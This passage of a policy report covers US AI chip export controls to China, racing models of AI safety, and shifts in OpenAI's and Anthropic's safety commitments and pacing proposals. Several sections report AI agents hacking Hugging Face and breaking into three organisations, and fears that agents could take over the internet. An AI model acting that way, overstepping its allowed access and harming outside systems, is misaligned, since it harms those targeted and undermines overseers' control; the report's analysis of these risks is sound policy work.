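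Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below the thresholds. When the bureau restricted its A100 and H100 chips in 2022, Nvidia made versions for China that exchanged data with each other more slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its language model. After the bureau restricted those versions too in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, which is better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one.

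Nvidia earns money from selling chips to Chinese developers, but those sales may strengthen American developers' competitors. When chips are scarce, American and Chinese developers may also be bidding for the same supply. But American developers depend on Nvidia, and its revenue from China helps pay for research on the chips they will buy next.

### Dependence or denial

Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who use American chips will remain dependent on them. In September 2026 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD warned that overly broad restrictions could speed up China's development of its own chips, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Some Trump officials similarly thought that selling China the H200, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, could slow China's push for chip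 independence without giving up the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

Security hawks in both parties reply that computing power is what China lacks, and that its armed forces would benefit from any chips its companies can buy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay that the most capable future models would need millions of chips, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. He did not think DeepSeek's cheaper training methods weakened the case for controls, because developers put the savings into building stronger models. The controls he supports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

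A leaked transcript supports the hawks' claim about scarcity, though DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's.

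Nvidia's plan to keep China dependent works only if China keeps buying, and Beijing has limited purchases. It barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips and now approves each H200 order individually. China can therefore import enough chips to relieve the worst shortages while it keeps building up Huawei. American controls may have partly driven Beijing to do this, as Nvidia could argue, but China adopted its plan to lead the world in semiconductors in 2014, several years before Washington began tightening the controls.

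### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The Biden administration issued its last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, days before Trump took office. Under the rule, the United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips without a licence, most other countries faced limits on their total computing power, and China and other adversaries could expect to be refused licences. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips, or renting computing power, through third countries.

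The Trump administration dropped the rule but at first tightened other controls, requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell even the H20 in China. In August 2025 it approved those sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a separate law bars the bureau from charging for licences. Former officials also objected to trading security decisions for revenue.

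Lau and colleagues recount that the government then approved the H200 in December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. The government's share rose to 25%. Each chip has to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government collects its share there as an import duty, which may help it avoid the ban on taxing exports.

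Nvidia was also lobbying Congress. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese customers could. With White House support, Nvidia led a campaign that kept the act out of the 2025 defence bill. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed other spending: $1 million for Trump's inauguration, another $1 million to dine with him, and a $25 million pledge towards his White House ballroom.

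The gifts don't prove that Nvidia bought the decision. Officials had their own argument for managed access, and chip controls had become part of Trump's trade negotiations with Beijing.

Supporters of tighter controls also spent money and put pressure on officials. Anthropic made donations to Public First. In December 2025 Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded an explanation of the H200 decision and a briefing before Commerce approved any licence. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, introduced a bill the same month to give Congress a say in such sales.

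The Commerce Department set formal conditions on chip exports to China in January 2026. Exporters must show that a sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that exports to China could not exceed half the number sold in the United States.

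### Approved chips and delivered chips

On 19 November 2026 Mast used a power in the export control law to publish normally confidential licensing records. Between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. These were mainly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May.

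All four buyers now appear on the Pentagon's list of companies it says are linked to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received more than 30% of the approved chips, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the period the records cover, as the conservative site RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out. Tencent, which accounted for about 17% of the chips, had been on the list since January 2025, so Commerce still has to explain that approval.

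Few of the chips seem to have arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, together little more than 2% of the approved total. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Warren nevertheless said in December that Nvidia had sold China "nearly a million advanced chips", apparently counting approvals as sales.

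Beijing's limits as well as Washington's kept deliveries small, so the low figures do not vindicate the licensing system. The deliveries are also more important than they look as a percentage. Tom's Hardware estimates that a cluster of 10,000 H200s is comparable to those that trained models of GPT-4's generation, though leading American developers now use more than 100,000 chips at once.

### Smuggling and the president's call to the board

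Licensing records cannot show how many chips reach China illegally. The best-known suspected route runs through Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that was a major Nvidia customer. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

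Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but that November Huang said publicly that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. Nvidia's general counsel also testified that week, and Mast concluded that the company "had controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

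By then Huang had resigned and returned. He resigned on 12 November amid questions about his links to a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him six days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Huang told the senators that Trump had called him twice before he was reinstated, and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about reinstating him.

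A president may reasonably worry about a change of leadership at a company as important to the economy as Nvidia, but the administration also decides where Nvidia may sell its chips and whether to punish it for breaking the rules. If Huang owes his job partly to Trump, both men have a reason to avoid a serious enforcement case. Warren also alleged that Trump and the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hold Nvidia shares, and House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether the Lutnick family's holdings influenced his decisions.

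The administration tightened the rules during the controversy. A regulation that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most shipments to several countries that could serve as transit points, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million deal to rent Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The regulation formally repealed Biden's diffusion rule but kept one of its main aims, closing the route through third countries.

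### The chip bills

A regulation can disappear with the next trade deal, so members of Congress want to put limits into law. These are the main bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported AI chips or check where they are | Cleared for the final defence bill |
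| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, including by Dutch and Japanese companies | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House separately |

Mast and Banks lead the campaign for the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Warren supports the first three bills. In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the White House to get the AI OVERWATCH provisions removed and the Chip Security Act changed.

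An early version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), shows how Congress could supervise sales. It relied mainly on a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse sales to China of any chip scoring 21,000 or more. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit would have been 4,800, making it much harder for Nvidia to design another powerful chip just for China.

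For less powerful chips such as the H200, Commerce would have had to send Congress the proposed licence 30 days before approving it. Congress could then have blocked the sale by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so blocking a sale he wanted would usually have required enough votes to override him. The amendment would also have cancelled existing licences and paused new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

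Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill, but the version the House passed in July had no comparable provisions. After Huang's reinstatement, the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. A version that circulated in November would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, but Eastland reported in December that the ban would last at least 18 months.

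Companies won some concessions. Under the MATCH Act, American officials must negotiate with allies before imposing controls on the allies' companies. An earlier version would have forbidden firms such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would let them do so with American permission. The Chip Security Act may also prove weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, notes that a March version allowed periodic inspections to count as a security measure. A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back before they arrive. Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but days before Huang's hearing the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use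 its tracking software.

As of 4 December the bills were not yet law. The negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the restrictions have a good chance of becoming law. Supporters of preemption also tried to use the defence bill in 2025, but they failed because overriding state laws divided Republicans in a way that chip exports do not.

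### Why the parties agree

The main conflict over chips is between Congress and the White House. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2, even though Trump's AI czar, David Sacks, opposed it. Fifteen other Republicans co-sponsored the bill. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that Sacks had shared a post blaming "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff for the campaign behind it.

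Republicans who resist domestic AI rules can treat chip controls as a matter of defence. Mast compares them to limits on arms sales, which the federal government has always regulated. In the terms Jacobson and colleagues use for state AI bills, chips belong to the security subsystem, where Republicans are used to supporting government restrictions. The controls don't override state laws or tell an American business how to use AI. Their costs fall mostly on a few large companies and their foreign customers.

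Representative Darrell Issa of California raised the usual objection to regulation, warning that "Congress is not a good regulator", but he voted present, and only two Republicans voted no. Trump's supporters could also back the AI OVERWATCH Act more easily than Sacks's opposition suggests, because Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. Mast could present the bill as making the president's own policy permanent.

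Democrats can support the same bill for additional reasons. Scott speaks of winning a race with China, while Warren sees a scandal about corporate influence as well as a security threat. They can agree on exports while still differing over domestic rules. At the hearing, Warren called for limits on AI development at home, then argued that Americans should oppose arming China's military whatever their "view of AI regulation generally" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

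Republicans and Democrats are less united when a vote implies criticism of Trump. At the January meeting, Republicans rejected a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endangered national security, though many of them disliked those sales. The scandal has since made some Republicans bolder. The Senate Banking Committee, which Republicans still control, has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not agree to testify on 17 December.

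## How rivalry affects developers' safety commitments

A developer that spends extra months making a model safe may fall behind a competitor that does not. Companies have cited this risk both to justify weakening their own safety commitments and to argue that everyone should slow down. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026 made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. In September 2026 the heads of several rival companies endorsed a slower pace of development but did not agree on a common limit.

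### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show when competition would lead AI developers to take risks. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works properly. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety.

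A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are five teams, µ is 2, enmity (e) is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all five choose the same level of safety (s), each has a one-in-five chance of winning. If one team then cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/µ, or 0.005, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the fifth of cases that the team would have won anyway, lowering its expected payoff by 0.002.

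If every team starts at a safety level of 0.6, a team gains 0.003 and loses 0.002 from the cut, so it makes it. The others reason the same way, and they all keep cutting until they reach 0.4, where the gain has fallen to 0.002 and equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 60%, although all five teams would have been better off at complete safety.

In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, teams choose s = µ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

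| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When everyone's capability is known, the strongest team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. With an enmity of 1, for example, a lead of 0.3 permits a safety level of just 0.3.

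These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and any of them can have an accident. In the model, every team feels the same enmity towards every other. It includes no government, and no customers or job applicants who prefer a careful company, so safety can only slow a team down. Armstrong and colleagues also left out uncertainty about how safe the other teams are. They suggested that teams could agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium, but did not model how anyone would enforce such an agreement.

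### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. The company promised not to release a model with either rating without adequate safeguards. But if a competitor releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that ability.

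OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done. It may then loosen its safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to prove it. OpenAI wrote that it added the requirement to stay more protective to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

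OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that a competitor's unsafe release would limit how much good OpenAI's safeguards could do. If anyone can get help with a bioweapon from another company's model, OpenAI prevents few attacks by making its model refuse. This argument is reasonable for deliberate misuse but much weaker for accidents, because a competitor's uncontrolled AI agent does not make OpenAI's agents less dangerous. A company can also be more protective than a very careless competitor and still be careless.

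The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has met it. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism when OpenAI published it. In the racing model, each team cuts safety a little in response to the others until they reach a dangerous equilibrium. OpenAI's conditions would slow that process but not necessarily stop it.

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework from September 2023, had no exception for competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible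 Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what remains of the promise to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
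| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show that they contain the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has adopted a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay such a model in a close race with one careless competitor, although the old policy would have required it to stop. The competitor's carelessness now frees Anthropic from its promise in the kind of race that is especially dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

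Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The announcement of the new policy gave other reasons too. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate. It added that some protections might be impossible for one company to provide. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A developer with no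 competitors would still face weak tests and state hackers, so the policy change only partly supports the racing model.

The rewrite also concerned future models more than existing safeguards. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025. Anthropic says it now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, and that in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of these reports. But competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient.

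Competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic claims that its 2023 policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it works partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an interest in promoting this account, but the mechanism is plausible because AI researchers are scarce. The racing model excludes this effect because nobody in it rewards a team for being safe.

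### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, seven months after Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. It linked to an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had.

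Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind in part because AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he believed had greatly accelerated progress since the summer. He also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

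His plan had three steps. First, each developer would accept embedded evaluators, independent experts with the same sort of continuing access to the company as its employees. They would check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks for regulators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, without waiting for anyone else.

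Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together.

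These endorsements committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had accepted the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a product may prevent customers from misusing it, but the company can still use the model to build a stronger one, which would leave the race that worries Amodei largely unchanged.

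Both governments that would have to agree on the third step reacted badly. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had indeed proposed to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while American companies slowed down.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticised this combination using a newer racing model from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players, one ahead of the other, and the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the benefit of winning. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, which resembles the situation Amodei describes, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up. The trailing side stops sprinting when it becomes more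 afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid. If the model is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might do more for a joint slowdown than the export controls, though the controls could still protect the American lead without an agreement.

Verification would be difficult as well. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect, but allowed underground tests. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in companies and countries that let them in.

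Amodei's proposal is largely compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because evaluators would mainly report on safety practices. A company that can see its competitors being careful has less reason to fear that its own caution will make it lose the race. Evaluators could still do harm if their reports told each company how close its competitors were.

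### From voluntary testing to the White House Accord

In May 2026, the Trump administration considered compulsory clearance for some new models, but it settled on voluntary measures. Trump's executive order in June relied on voluntary testing, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The accord includes a promise of outside assessments, and Amodei later wrote that it "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators.

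The accord brought in companies that had not supported a slowdown. Zuckerberg signed it two weeks after his dissent, and Trump signed while still rejecting a slowdown in AI development. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord and still train new models as fast as it liked. The laws in California and New York at least let the state fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework.

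### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has done the most to slow itself down, at least by its own account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November that embedded evaluators had started work at the company and that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

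Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its staff may not use the model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps AI from speeding up its own development before people have studied the new model. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

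The gap between those figures fits the racing model well. Anthropic accepts a short delay by itself and would accept one at least four times as long if its competitors had to delay too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

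Google did not visibly slow down, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's call. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the same commentary. These releases show that Anthropic cannot count on its competitors to wait, but they do not prove that Google neglected safety. A company could train its next model more slowly while releasing several versions of the current one.

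Both Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but with less access than they promised. The blogger thezvi, who praised the original commitment, wrote in December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators were not getting fully "employee-like access". Companies have a reason to limit access even if they have nothing else to hide, because they have valuable trade secrets to protect. The limited access is a serious weakness, since an evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to show is much like the outside testers developers already used.

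Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. Amodei suggested METR as an evaluator, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident and says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. If that figure is right, Accenture would have a strong reason not to upset Anthropic. Banks do not choose the supervisors regulators place inside them, so the comparison with banking holds only if somebody other than the developer appoints the evaluators.

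In his second essay, Amodei therefore proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety measures that become stricter as models become more capable. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence. Thezvi supports most of this but doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company determined to get round them. He notes that Anthropic itself writes one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separately.

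Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, rejected the plan as too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build the technology first.

### Why rivals moved in the same direction

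The July incident best explains why the companies acted when they did. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. When Altman endorsed Amodei's call, he said that pacing had already been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons. The two companies that moved first were also the two with embarrassing accidents to explain, since Anthropic had just had to admit that its own models had broken into three organisations.

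But the accident does not explain why OpenAI chose embedded evaluators. OpenAI adopted that idea on the day Anthropic proposed it, which is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's promise leading to another's. The two companies are fierce competitors, and Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay despite the lawsuit between them. A company can dislike its rivals intensely and still fear an accident that would hurt them all, contrary to the racing model's assumption that enmity makes a company less careful. Agreeing was also easy because an endorsement required nothing of them.

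Political pressure explains less about September's endorsements, because the president was pushing the other way, but it probably explains the accord. Companies that disagreed about slowing down could all sign a voluntary document sponsored by the president, especially when the alternative might be a law. Alberto also credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about the dangers of AI, with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Companies may have wanted to reassure the public as well as the White House.

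Another possible explanation is commercial. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has more to gain than its followers from a rule that slows everyone down. However, this motive does not explain why Anthropic postponed its own training while Google kept releasing models. One possible reason, according to the racing model, is that the team with the largest lead can take the most precautions and still win. If Anthropic keeps its waiting period even as its lead shrinks, that will be better evidence that it acts on principle than anything it did in 2026.

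### Antitrust law and joint slowdowns

American law makes the second step of Amodei's plan risky. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to develop models more slowly as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. It adds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint research, would only partly protect such a pact.

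Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between developers to slow down. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release new models less often, each could spend less on research and keep charging for its old models without worrying that a rival would overtake it. Customers would get less for their money whether or not the models became safer. The companies could profit from the agreement even if they sincerely believed in the danger. Private parties might also challenge such an agreement, as Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows.

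Some kinds of cooperation carry less risk than others. A company can delay its own model without agreeing to anything with its competitors, and it can admit evaluators without discussing its release dates with anyone. Amodei also wants companies to set voluntary safety standards together while they wait for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such standards are probably easier to defend than a limit on the speed of research, unless they become a disguised way of setting one.

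Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support, and his September plan included an antitrust waiver for developers that agreed to limit their pace. Congress could grant one, preferably with a regulator to check that the companies were limiting dangerous research and not competition in general. Congress could instead impose the waiting period on every frontier developer, which would make a private agreement unnecessary and also bind a company like Meta that saw no reason to join one.

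## Whether AI regulation has been captured by the industry

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation, such as a compulsory waiting period for frontier developers, to hold back its competitors. Others accuse AI companies of using talk of safety to avoid binding rules. Both call the result regulatory capture.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. Governments have powers that companies lack, such as the power to shut competitors out of a market. An industry can offer politicians votes and money to use those powers on its behalf, while most voters never notice what this costs them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

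In Stigler's version, established companies welcome strict rules because newcomers can't afford them. Later writers pointed out that an industry can also capture a regulator to weaken or prevent rules, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

Gary Becker, another economist, published a model in 1983 in which several groups compete for influence. Each spends money and effort to win benefits or avoid costs, and its success depends on how much pressure its opponents exert and how well it stops its own members from free-riding. Wasteful policies meet more resistance. If a licensing law brought large developers $100 million and cost start-ups and their customers $300 million, to use invented figures, the losers would have reason to spend up to three times as much to fight it as the winners would to pass it. The law might still pass if the losers organised badly,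 but Becker expected such losses to limit what any one industry could obtain.

By Becker's logic, groups other than AI companies could also capture AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the established groups whose interests AI threatens. Any of them might press a regulator to hold the technology back. The paper adds that capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

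A rule that pleases an industry may also be good for everyone else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without that match by itself establishing capture. To prove capture by his standard, a critic must say what the public interest required, show that the industry tried to change the policy, and show that its efforts moved the policy away from that interest. The resemblance between California's SB 53 and Anthropic's requests therefore does little to prove capture.

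People also disagree about what the public interest requires. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) lists 14 different goals that experts gave in 2024 when asked what AI regulation should achieve, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. A weak law may look like good policy to someone who puts innovation first and like evidence of capture to someone who fears a catastrophe.

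### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

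Dickinson makes the best general case for this kind of suspicion, though he does not discuss Anthropic. He argues that legislators know too little about a new technology to write good rules for it, so they turn for help to the companies that understand it. He prefers general laws against fraud and negligence, which apply to every industry and give lobbyists less to bargain over. But courts usually apply those laws after someone has suffered harm, so they do little to reassure people worried about an engineered pandemic.

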